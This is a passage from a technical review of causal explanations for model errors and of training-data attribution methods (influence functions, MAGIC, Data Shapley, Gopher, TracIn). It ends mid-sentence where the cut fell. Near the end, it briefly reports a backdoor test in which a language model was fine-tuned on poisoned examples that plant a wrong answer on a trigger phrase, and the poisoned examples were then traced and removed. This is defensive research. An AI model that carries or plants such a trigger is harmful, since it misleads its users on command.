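Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used network, classifies as a wash basin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is sufficient for that class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete explanation raises the confidence to about 0.76, and masking its pixels changes the classification to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original confidence takes 82 per cent of the image. The added pixels lower the confidence, even though the network also classifies them as a wash basin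 on their own.

In another photograph, a small set of pixels is sufficient for "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from it changes the class to "newt". The whole image is again classified as "ladybug". So pixels that are sufficient when the rest of the image is masked may not be sufficient when more of it is visible. Logic-based methods use a stricter definition, in which a sufficient set guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. However, they can compute such sets efficiently only for restricted kinds of model, such as linear ones. Kelly and Chockler's algorithms need no access to the inside of the model and take about six seconds per image on ResNet50.

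Anyone who uses such explanations to study errors has to define the outcome carefully. Masking the complete explanation for "ladybug" changed the predicted class to "leaf beetle". If "ladybug" had been wrong, "leaf beetle" might have been wrong too. A search for a cause of the error should therefore define the outcome as "the prediction is wrong", and the minimal sets may then be larger.

### Alice and the Old Boys' Club Bank

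A loan example by Urbaniak and colleagues shows what intermediate steps can add. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants, lends to those who pass, and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Neither her gender nor her credit was therefore a cause by the but-for test.

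The 2015 definition distinguishes between Alice's gender and her credit. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold this fact fixed as the witness, changing her gender gets her the loan. Changing her credit does not get her the loan under any witness. Her gender is therefore the actual cause of the rejection, and it preempted her credit.

This verdict depends on the order in which the bank checks gender and credit. Its policy is to lend only to men with good credit. A second bank could apply the same policy but check credit first, and gender only if the credit is good. It would make the same decision about every applicant, but the actual cause of Alice's rejection would be her credit. Someone who sees only applications and decisions cannot tell the two banks apart, and would have to name gender and credit as a joint cause, with a degree of 1/2 each. Like the accurate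 throw that misses, the witness also creates an impossible combination, in which the bank checks the credit of a man with bad credit and he does not fail the check.

A second version of the example involves chance. The bank checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and still rejects everyone it does not check. Men who pass always get the loan, and men who fail get it 5 per cent of the time. Women who pass get it 90 per cent of the time, and women who fail never do.

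For Alice, PS is 1 for both gender and credit when the other feature is taken as known, because a woman with bad credit never gets a loan. PNS is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for gender, since to get a loan as a man she would need both a check and a lenient loan officer. For credit it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.180. PNS ranks credit above gender, although the bank probably never looked at her credit. The calculation works out the result of the check again after each change, so it loses the information about what happened to her.

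### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak and colleagues combine witnesses with probabilities in a score called Probabilistic Causal Impact. The analyst sets three parts of it:

- a selection distribution, which determines how often to change each group of suspected causes and how often to hold each group of witnesses;
- a distribution of alternative values, which matters for features such as income that can change in many ways;
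- a scoring rule, which for a yes-or-no outcome gives 1 if the outcome occurs with the actual values and disappears with the alternative ones, and 0 otherwise.

The program samples the background factors, a group of suspects and a group of witnesses. It runs the causal model once with the suspects at their actual values and once with alternative values, holding the witnesses fixed both times, and then applies the scoring rule. A feature's score is the average over many samples. Samples that don't change the feature count as zero.

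For Alice, the program changes gender, credit or both, each a third of the time, and holds the result of the credit check fixed in half of the draws. The table gives her chance of getting the loan after each change.

| Change | Check result free to change | Check result held | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0.045 | 0.710 | 0.378 |
| Credit only | 0.180 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Both | 0.900 | 0.710 | 0.805 |

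The first column contains the two PNS values. In the second, changing her gender usually succeeds, because in most cases she did not fail a check and the program holds that fixed. Each feature's score is a third of the sum of the two averages in which it changes, which gives 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit. Urbaniak and colleagues publish 0.263 and 0.199 because their worked calculation multiplies twice by the two-thirds chance of drawing the feature, whereas their general definition does so only once. Gender now ranks above credit with either calculation.

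The analyst's choices determine how far gender outscores credit. Most of each feature's score comes from the row in which both features change, and that row adds the same amount to each. If the program changed only one feature at a time, gender's score would be about four times credit's. If the program held the check result fixed in fewer than about 16 per cent of draws, credit would rank first again.

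Changing several features at once can also attribute one feature's effect to another. The bank rejects Bob, a man with bad credit, whose published scores are 0.119 for credit and 0.019 for gender. Urbaniak and colleagues want gender to have a positive score because being male made a credit check likely. But changing Bob's gender alone never gets him the loan, with or without the witness. Gender gets a positive score only because some draws also change his credit. Halpern's minimality clause would exclude gender from those groups of changed features.

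The score is still closely related to actual causation. Urbaniak and colleagues assume that the background factors are fixed, that every permitted combination of suspects, witnesses and alternative values has positive weight, and that no suspect is fully determined by the others. They prove that a group of suspects then has a positive score exactly when changing it, while holding some witnesses fixed, removes the outcome. The groups that have a positive score and contain no smaller group with a positive score are exactly Halpern's actual causes.

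Under Halpern's definition, a single witness set, however odd, is enough to establish a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who drops a match near a petrol station. In one version the match lands beside the pump. In another it sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the pump. The match is an actual cause of the fire in both, but most people would hold the person less responsible in the second. Averaging can reflect this difference if the analyst gives unusual circumstances little weight.

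However, averaging can give a real but rare dependence a score close to zero. If only one of the 1,024 subsets of ten possible witnesses reveals the dependence, and all subsets are equally likely, the score is at most about 0.001, and finding that subset by sampling takes about as long as checking all of them. The problem is smaller when most of the witnesses are irrelevant, because holding an irrelevant variable fixed changes nothing. If one witness reveals the dependence and the other nine have no effect, half of all subsets reveal it. In Urbaniak and colleagues' tests, sampling remained workable for models several times larger than an exhaustive search could handle.

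Dilution also makes scores depend on how many steps the model records. In Pearl's example, a desert traveller has two enemies, one who poisons his water and one who shoots a hole in his canteen. In the version where the poison kills him, the poisoner scores 1/3 and the shooter 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues then make the poison fatal only one time in ten, and consider a case where it does kill him. The poisoner's score falls to 5/24, which they welcome because someone who uses an unreliable method seems less responsible. But they explain that the drop comes from the extra variable that records whether the poison was fatal. This variable adds possible witnesses, which halves the weight of the most revealing combination.

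### Rival definitions

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects that the Halpern-Pearl definitions were developed by testing each version on examples and changing it when a verdict looked wrong. He argues that there are too many examples, and too many conflicting intuitions about them, for this method to settle which definition is right. He returns to an older idea, also familiar from legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the three-neighbour example, two positive labels are enough for a positive prediction whatever the third is, and neither is enough alone, so each label is a cause in its own right.

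Beckers formalises six notions of sufficiency and two of necessity, which combine into twelve definitions of actual cause. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, but none is equivalent to the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions. He prefers another, which requires the candidate cause and some other events to be sufficient together for the outcome along a network of intermediate variables. It also requires that, when the candidate has a different value, the same other events are not sufficient along any part of that network. He argues that his preferred definition handles Halpern and Pearl's examples better than their definitions do.

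For a model with only inputs and an output, the two approaches pick out the same inputs, so the choice between them matters little. A group of inputs is sufficient if it fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. If an input belongs to a minimal sufficient group, the rest of that group is not sufficient, so some change to this input and the inputs outside the group flips the output. Changing only the inputs outside the group cannot flip it. The input must therefore belong to a minimal set whose change flips the output, which makes it part of an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The reverse follows in the same way.

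In 2017 the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn proposed a definition of actual causation in which a cause must raise the probability of the outcome while variables off the causal path stay at their actual values. Pearl had earlier kept the yes-or-no definition and calculated the probability, given the evidence, that an event meets it. In the desert case, a toxicology report showing cyanide raises this probability to 1 for the poisoner and lowers it to 0 for the shooter.

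Some philosophers instead define causes by following the process that produced the outcome. At the first bank, the decision about Alice comes directly from her gender, while her credit could have affected it only by causing her to fail a check that never took place. A decision tree can work the same way, since each case goes through only the tests on its own branch. In an ordinary neural network, nearly every input feeds into nearly every later value, so this approach rarely rules out a feature as a cause.

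## Contribution as the effect of changing the training data

A developer deciding whether to delete a batch of training records needs to predict how an error would change without them, whether or not the records were necessary, sufficient or actual causes. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this task predictive data attribution. It gives each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example counts as usual and 0 if it is absent, and writes f(w) for a measurement on the model trained with weights w. The measurement is typically the loss on one test case, which is higher when the prediction is worse. Removing or reweighting an example changes only that example's weight. Correcting an example sets the faulty version's weight to 0 and the corrected version's weight to 1.

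Suppose a railway's model predicts the delay of the morning train as the average of ten recorded delays. Six records correctly show no delay, but a software fault has entered the same false ten-minute delay four times, so the model predicts 4 minutes. On a day when the train is on time, the model's loss, ½(prediction − truth)², is 8.

### From leave-one-out effects to influence functions

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in the measurement when the developer removes that example and retrains. Removing one of the faulty records lowers the railway's prediction to 3.33 minutes and its loss to 5.56, so the effect on the loss is −2.44.

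A record's measured contribution depends on whether we measure the error or the loss. If the railway counts any prediction above one minute as an error, removing even three of the faulty records does not fix the error, because the prediction is still 1.43 minutes. Each record's leave-one-out effect on the error is therefore zero, as in other cases of overdetermination. The loss is more sensitive and shows that each faulty record makes the prediction worse.

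Exact leave-one-out effects require one training run per example. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate all of them from a single trained model. The derivation, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review, assumes that the parameters θ minimise the average loss L over n training examples:

1. Perturb one weight. Add ε times the loss of example z to the average loss, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new total. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.
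2. Differentiate the optimum. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0. Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L.
3. Apply the inverse Hessian: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ).
4. Project onto the test loss by multiplying by its gradient: I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

A positive value means that giving z more weight would raise the test loss, so z is harmful to this prediction. Removing z would change the test loss by an estimated −I/n. The formula includes the Hessian because it measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. A gradient of the same size from one example moves the parameters further in a direction that few other examples constrain.

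For the railway, H is 1, the gradient for a faulty record is 4 − 10 = −6, and the gradient for the punctual train is 4. The influence is therefore 24, and the estimated effect of removal is −2.4, close to the true effect of −2.44.

### Deep networks break the derivation

The derivation requires a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually don't meet this condition. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions where training stops, so the inverse Hessian may not exist. The Hessian's size is another obstacle, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

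The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues. The small damping term λ makes the sum invertible. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two ways to apply the inverse without building the full matrix. LiSSA approximates the inverse with a series, often over thousands of steps, while EK-FAC treats each layer separately and factors that layer's block of the matrix into two much smaller matrices.

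These repairs also change what the score estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Juhan Bae and others showing that practical influence calculations can instead estimate, roughly, how the trained network would change if it gave the example less weight while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. That may be useful to know, but it is a different counterfactual from retraining without the example. The 2026 paper adds that when a system gathers data as it learns, removing an early example can change which examples arrive later.

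Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, treats training as one long calculation in which every update depends on the data weights, and applies the chain rule backwards through all the updates. This gives the exact derivative of f for that run, even if the run did not converge to an optimum. The training procedure has to be smooth, meaning that slight changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly, and many standard procedures have to be modified to meet this condition. In tests that removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, MAGIC's predictions for a small image classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing.

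Even an exact derivative can poorly predict the effect of removing training data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the backward derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, compounding to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was about 0.2, which is consistent with chance. When Lee and colleagues attributed only 100 steps at a time in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

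MAGIC also needs a new backward pass for each test case. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) therefore studies how to estimate the influence of every training example on many test cases with limited compute. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend the older formula by showing that influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss is convex.

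### Data Shapley values

Leave-one-out effects and influence functions start from the full dataset, where one example can hide the contribution of another. Data Shapley values also consider smaller datasets. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint reward among the players who earned it. Let V(S) be the score of a model trained on the subset S of the dataset D. The value of example i is

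φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution of i to S. The formula averages it over all subsets of each size, and then over sizes, giving every size the same weight.

Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three conditions. An example that never changes the score gets a value of zero, and two examples that always contribute equally get the same value. When the score is a sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each one. Only this formula meets all three conditions, up to a constant factor.

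To apply the Shapley value to the railway's error, let V(S) be 1 if the model trained on S predicts more than one minute, and 0 otherwise. Any subset with at least one faulty record produces the error. If the railway adds the ten records in random order, the error appears with the first faulty record, and each of the four faulty records is equally likely to be first. Each faulty record therefore has a Shapley value of 1/4, and each correct record has a value of zero.

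Now suppose each faulty record is absent independently with probability ε. The probability of sufficiency (PS) of a faulty record is 1 whatever ε is, because adding the record to a dataset without the error always produces the error. If the fault had entered the false delay 100 times, PS would still be 1 for each copy, but each copy's Shapley value would fall to 1/100 because Shapley values divide a fixed total among the records.

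The two are nevertheless related. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of a faulty record is ε³, the chance that the other three are absent. Averaging ε³ over all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives 1/4, the Shapley value. More generally, for any yes-or-no error that adding data never prevents, the Shapley value is PNS under a prior that treats every rate of missing data as equally likely. PS differs in what it conditions on, and its user has to choose the prior, as Psi's developers did. If an example can also prevent the error, the Shapley value subtracts the cases where it does, while PS ignores them.

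Weighting every training-set size equally is a questionable choice for repairing a model, because about half the weight goes to sets less than half as large as the real one. A developer who plans to delete a few records will never train on sets that small. *Beta Shapley* (2021) argues that uniform weights can make it harder to capture the influence of individual data. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) objects that the value depends on the particular dataset drawn, and instead averages over datasets from the same source.

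Exact values require training a model on every subset of the data, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by sampling. Their program puts the examples in random order, adds them one at a time, retrains after each and records the change in score. Once the score is close to that of the full dataset, the program stops and counts the remaining contributions as zero. They also valued whole sources of data, scoring 22 British health centres by how much their patient records helped to predict colon cancer. Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They suggest that this was because age, the strongest predictor in the general population, did not differ significantly between Nottingham patients with and without the disease.

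### Groups that a rule can describe

A list of harmful examples may not tell a developer what went wrong with the data, whereas a description of the group they belong to might. Gopher, a system by Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, searches for such descriptions. It explains a model's bias, F, which may be the gap between two groups of people in the rate of favourable predictions, or in how often the model recognises those who deserve one. The causal responsibility of a set of training examples S is

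R(S) = [F(original model) − F(model trained without S)] / F(original model)

If removing S reduces the gap from 0.20 to 0.12, S has a responsibility of 0.4. A value of 1 means the bias disappears, and a negative value means it grows. S counts as a root cause if removing it reduces the bias without reversing it.

This score is a graded but-for test for groups. If two groups would each produce the full bias alone, both get a responsibility of zero, because removing either one leaves the bias unchanged. A rule that covers both groups would reveal them, but Gopher's rules join conditions only with "and", as in "male, married and working under 40 hours", so Gopher can find the two groups together only if they share a broader description.

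Gopher uses influence functions to estimate the effect of each group. The simplest estimate adds up the influences of the group's members, as if removing one didn't change the effects of the others. The second-order version divides the sum by the number of examples left, instead of the original number, and corrects for the difference in curvature between the group's loss and that of the whole dataset. In either case, Gopher multiplies the estimated change in the parameters by the gradient of the bias to estimate the change in bias.

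The railway example shows what can go wrong. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simple estimate of the parameter change but accounts for the curvature of the measurement. The table shows both approaches applied to the loss.

| Estimated change in loss | One faulty record removed | All four removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −2.44 | −8.00 |
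| Sum of influences | −2.40 | −9.60 |
| Gopher's second-order parameter change | −2.67 | −16.00 |
| Heo and colleagues' correction | −2.22 | −6.72 |
| Both corrections together | −2.44 | −8.00 |

The sum of influences predicts that the loss will fall from 8 to −1.6, which is impossible. It underestimates how far the prediction moves, giving 2.4 minutes instead of 4, and does not account for the loss flattening out as the prediction improves. These two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the first makes the estimate worse.

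On a German credit dataset, Pradhan and colleagues found that the second-order estimates came closest to the results of retraining, especially when the parameters changed little. For neural networks trained on census records, these estimates greatly understated the effects, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for such models.

The search for rules starts with single conditions, such as "age over 45", and builds longer rules by merging two that differ in one condition. Two tests keep the number of rules manageable:

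- The rule must cover at least a minimum share of the data, for example 5 per cent. Adding conditions can only shrink a group, so Gopher can safely drop every extension of a rule that fails.
- A merged rule must have a higher estimated responsibility than each of the two rules it came from. Longer rules are harder to read, so they have to earn their place.

Gopher then ranks the surviving rules by responsibility divided by the share of data covered, and skips any that overlap too much with a rule already chosen. The second test is a heuristic and can discard good candidates. Suppose one rule covers 10 per cent of the data with a responsibility of 0.40, and a narrower one covers 5 per cent with 0.38. The narrower rule would rank much higher, but Gopher drops it because its responsibility is lower than the broader rule's.

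Gopher can also propose updating a group of records instead of removing them. It looks for the one change, such as a different marital status, that most reduces the bias when applied to every record in the group. It considers only values that can occur, and it estimates the result by taking a single training step on the changed data. The update shows which fields matter, but it may not make the records more accurate, because Gopher chooses it only to reduce bias.

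### Redundant and complementary examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that summed influences often rank groups of training examples well even when the predicted sizes of their effects are far off. Their theory shows that this need not hold for every dataset. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that any method that predicts a subset's effect by adding fixed scores assigns each example the same contribution whatever else is in the training set. Averaging an example's contributions over subsets, as Shapley values do, therefore returns its original score.

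Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of examples that depends on whether the two push the model in directions that have similar effects on the measurement. They prove for logistic regression that two similar examples with the same label are redundant, so adding both helps less than the sum of their separate effects. Two similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies. When they used the corrected score to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the competing methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing by ordinary influence did worse than choosing at random.

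*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) measures uncertainty instead of loss. It approximates the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. A group of training examples is scored by its information loss, which is how much the entropy (uncertainty) of the test prediction increases when the group is missing.

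Suppose two identical training examples are the only ones relevant to a test case, and the variance of the prediction is 1 with neither, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. The entropy changes by half the natural logarithm of the ratio of variances. Removing one copy loses 0.20 units of information, but removing both loses 0.55, more than twice as much, so summing the scores for removing each copy alone underestimates the joint effect. Starting from no data, the first copy gains 0.35 and the second only 0.20, so summing the scores for adding each copy alone overestimates the gain from adding both.

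Finding the best group would require checking every combination, so Tailor and colleagues pick examples one at a time and update the variance after each choice, which gives near-duplicates of chosen examples low scores. They used a version based on information gain to select 500 images, 1 per cent of a standard training set, and retrained a classifier on them. The classifier reached 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 30.8 for a random selection and 23.2 for the images with the highest average influence. Much of the gap came from an uneven mix of classes, but selecting by influence still did worse when every class had an equal quota.

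A drawback of the information score for explaining an error is that it can identify the examples that settled a prediction, but not whether they made it right or wrong. The score has no sign, and in the Gaussian process the variance depends on the inputs, not on their labels.

### One training run or an average over many

All these scores compare the model with others that a different dataset would have produced. In *Responsibility*, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) reject such comparisons. They argue that training is partly random, so the examples that matter most in general may not be the ones that shaped a particular model. Their method instead records what happened in the actual run. After each training step, it measures how far every parameter moved and adds that distance to a running total for each example in the batch. To explain a prediction, it finds the parameter with the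 strongest activation on the test case and returns the training example that moved this parameter the most.

Recording these movements requires no retraining and no Hessian, but distance moved is a doubtful measure of responsibility. Suppose the railway's model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn. If the faulty records come first, they move it by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63 minutes. The first scores highest only because of its position, since any of the others would have had the same effect there. The next record is correct and moves the prediction back by 4.69 minutes, so it scores higher than three of the faulty records even though it reduced the error. Khadivpour and colleagues mention tracking upward and downward movements separately, which would help with this problem. When a batch contains several examples, they all get the same credit.

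The test case also affects which example is returned only by determining which parameter is chosen. In one experiment, a classifier mistook seven pullovers for coats, and the same training image was rated most responsible for six of the errors. That might reveal a common source of error, but any test cases that most activate the same parameter will share an example. In a study with 300 participants, people who saw these examples guessed the model's prediction correctly 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for influence functions. Showing the most similar training image from the predicted class did about as well, at 64.8 per cent, without using any record of training.

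MAGIC also explains a single run, but it still estimates a counterfactual, which is how that run would have gone with different weights on the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data. They justify this by splitting the expected error of any attribution method into two parts. The first is the gap between the method's prediction and the average result over random seeds, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data alone. Fixing the seed removes the second part, and it suits a company that has to explain why the model it deployed refused a particular applicant.

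An explanation of one training run may not apply to the next model. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. A developer who deletes the worst-ranked blocks and retrains with a new seed therefore has little reason to expect the predicted improvement. Scores averaged over several runs are more useful for that purpose. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes how TRAK, another attribution method, combines several trained models because the same data can give widely different results under different seeds. Averages can miss examples that change the spread of results without changing the mean, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues look for such examples. A ranking for one run and a ranking over many need not agree, because they follow different specifications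 in the sense of *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*.

Findings about groups of blocks were much more consistent across runs than findings about single blocks. In Lee and colleagues' models, worked arithmetic examples were repeatedly over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Their average score was close to zero, so adding up the scores would suggest that the whole group hardly mattered. But when Lee and colleagues deleted the whole group and continued training with three different seeds, the models solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after deleting the same amount of data at random. The worked examples shared the format of the test, which may account for part of the effect.

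## The case against reading the scores as causes

In the three-neighbour example, each positive label has a probability of necessity of 0.18, a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.95, but under the but-for test it is not a cause of the error. Sceptics conclude that such scores reflect the analyst's choices more than what went wrong.

### The analyst picks the alternative worlds

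PN and PS need a probability for every alternative set of labels, and the analyst supplies it. The figures above assume that each label flips independently with probability 0.1. Other rates give one label these scores:

| Assumed chance that a label flips | PS | PN | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

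The classifier, the recorded labels and the error are the same in every row. When the assumed rate is low, PN is close to twice that rate. A developer who treats a PN of 0.02 as a finding about the label is therefore mostly restating the rate she assumed.

No rate is neutral. A rate of 0.5 makes all eight sets of labels equally likely, which assumes that the recorded labels carry no information. Averaging PNS over every rate from 0 to 1 gives each label its Shapley value, 1/3, but weighting all rates equally is also a choice.

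The best reply is that a team can often measure the rate of labeling mistakes by rechecking a few hundred training labels. For rates between 0.01 and 0.2, the probability of sufficiency (PS) stays between 0.89 and 0.995, although the probability of necessity (PN) still ranges from 0.02 to 0.33. Rechecking can also show whether mistakes come in clusters. This matters more, because both scores are zero if the three labels can only change together.

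The ranking of labels by score is more robust than the scores themselves. If the prediction is a weighted vote and every label flips independently at the same rate, then of two labels that both favour the mistake, the one with the larger weight has a PN and a PS at least as high as the other's, whatever the rate. This is because it can change the outcome of every vote that the lighter label could change in its place. The ordering is not guaranteed when some labels are more reliable than others. But for a developer who only wants to know which labels to inspect first, the objection matters much less than the table suggests.

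### Exact scores that disagree

Methods for scoring training data often rank the same examples differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, by Zhe Li, Wei Zhao, Peixin Zhang and Jun Sun, supports the view that the rankings can differ even when the computation is exact. This is a stronger objection to reading the scores as causes than the rough approximations that researchers tend to blame.

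A specification, as Li and colleagues use the term, fixes a behaviour B (such as the loss on a test case q), an intervention on training example k, and the training process that produces a new model after the intervention.

If θ stands for the actual model's parameters and θₖ for those of the new model, the influence of example k is

I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ) ]

where the average is over any randomness in training or evaluation. Leave-one-out scores, influence functions and simpler gradient methods, which take one more training step on the example, follow different specifications. Even the similarity between two examples' internal representations fits the scheme, because it equals the effect of one step on an artificial loss that ignores labels.

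To compare exact answers, Li and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, and a form of logistic regression with a single optimum. They trained the model on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of these by influence on each of 1,000 test cases. The table shows how well pairs of rankings agreed when one choice changed, as measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

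| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.04 |

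The logit is the model's raw score for the correct class, and the hard margin is that score minus the highest score of any wrong class. The soft margin is a smoothed version of the hard margin that rises exactly when the loss falls, so the soft margin and the loss must produce the same ranking.

The last row is the strongest evidence against speaking of "the" influence of an example. Taking one more step on an image gave rankings almost unrelated to those from re-optimising with slightly more weight on it. The evidence on interventions is weaker. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, giving one image an extra weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding about 2,000 copies of it, and few people would expect that to mirror the effect of removing a single copy.

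Li and colleagues held the specification fixed to measure approximation error separately. For one-step updates, they compared the usual straight-line estimate with the step's actual effect. As the step grew, agreement fell for the loss and the hard margin but stayed high for the logit, which changes linearly with this model's parameters. For re-optimisation, the influence-function estimate became less accurate as the example's extra weight increased.

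A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, gave broadly similar results, except that the rankings by removal and by extra weight were now almost unrelated, with agreements of −0.05 and 0.06. These agreements are hard to interpret because the two scores had the same sign for only 5 to 11 per cent of the examples, far below chance. This suggests that re-optimising shifted the network in much the same way whichever example had changed.

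The choice of behaviour also matters for finding faults. Li and colleagues gave 20 per cent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, trained a larger network, and ranked the images by their estimated harm to its performance on 5,000 correctly labelled ones. GradSim compares gradients once, at the end of training, and TracIn sums these comparisons over several points during training. LiSSA approximates an influence function. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.20 for a random one.

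| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| LiSSA | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Deleting the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used the logit, but by only 1.1 points when it used the loss, the default.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations copied from other questions. Scores based on the answer found the wrong answers well, with areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the explanation stayed near chance, at 0.11 to 0.13. The reverse was true for the copied explanations, where GradSim reached 0.60 with the explanation's loss and 0.24 with the answer's margin. Similarity between internal representations was no better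 than chance at finding wrong answers, at 0.10, but reached 0.98 when they combined it with information about the example's training loss and the chosen behaviour.

In another test, the model learned from 500 training examples to give a planted wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. Another 500 examples contained the trigger in a harmless context with the correct answer. TracIn scored 0.87 at finding the harmful examples when the behaviour it traced was the answer's logit, 0.48 when it was the loss on the whole response, and 0.10 when it was the loss on the explanation. Deleting the top tenth of the examples in the logit ranking cut the attack's success rate from 81 to 5 per cent, about as much as deleting the harmful examples themselves. When Li and colleagues based the scores on prompts or answers that did not match the attack, no choice of behaviour scored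 above 0.31.

These results show that "influence" refers to several quantities, each of which can still be real and useful once specified. A developer who plans to delete a batch of records and retrain has already chosen the intervention and the training process. Choosing the behaviour to measure is harder, because "the answer is wrong" is a yes-or-no event and gradient methods need a smooth substitute for it.

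However, specification cannot explain all the disagreement. When used to find wrong labels, TracIn did best with the logit and LiSSA with the hard margin. If choosing a behaviour only meant choosing a question, the same behaviour should have been best for every method. Approximation error probably contributes, but Li and colleagues could not measure it in these larger tests because exact answers would have required too much retraining.

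### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Feature attributions divide a model's output among its input features. SHAP does this with Shapley values, adding features in random order just as Data Shapley adds training examples. A feature's value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known. These values are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, is also complete and linear.

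Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions with these properties need not reveal anything about how the model responds when a feature changes. A one-feature example from Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, illustrates this. A model gives each person the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is 2. The positive value might encourage them to raise x, but 2 is the maximum score, so any change in x would lower it. Altering the model only for people far from x = 1 can also change the average, and therefore the Shapley value, to any number without affecting the model's behaviour near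 x = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case being explained, there is a model that has both. The proof has two premises besides completeness and linearity:

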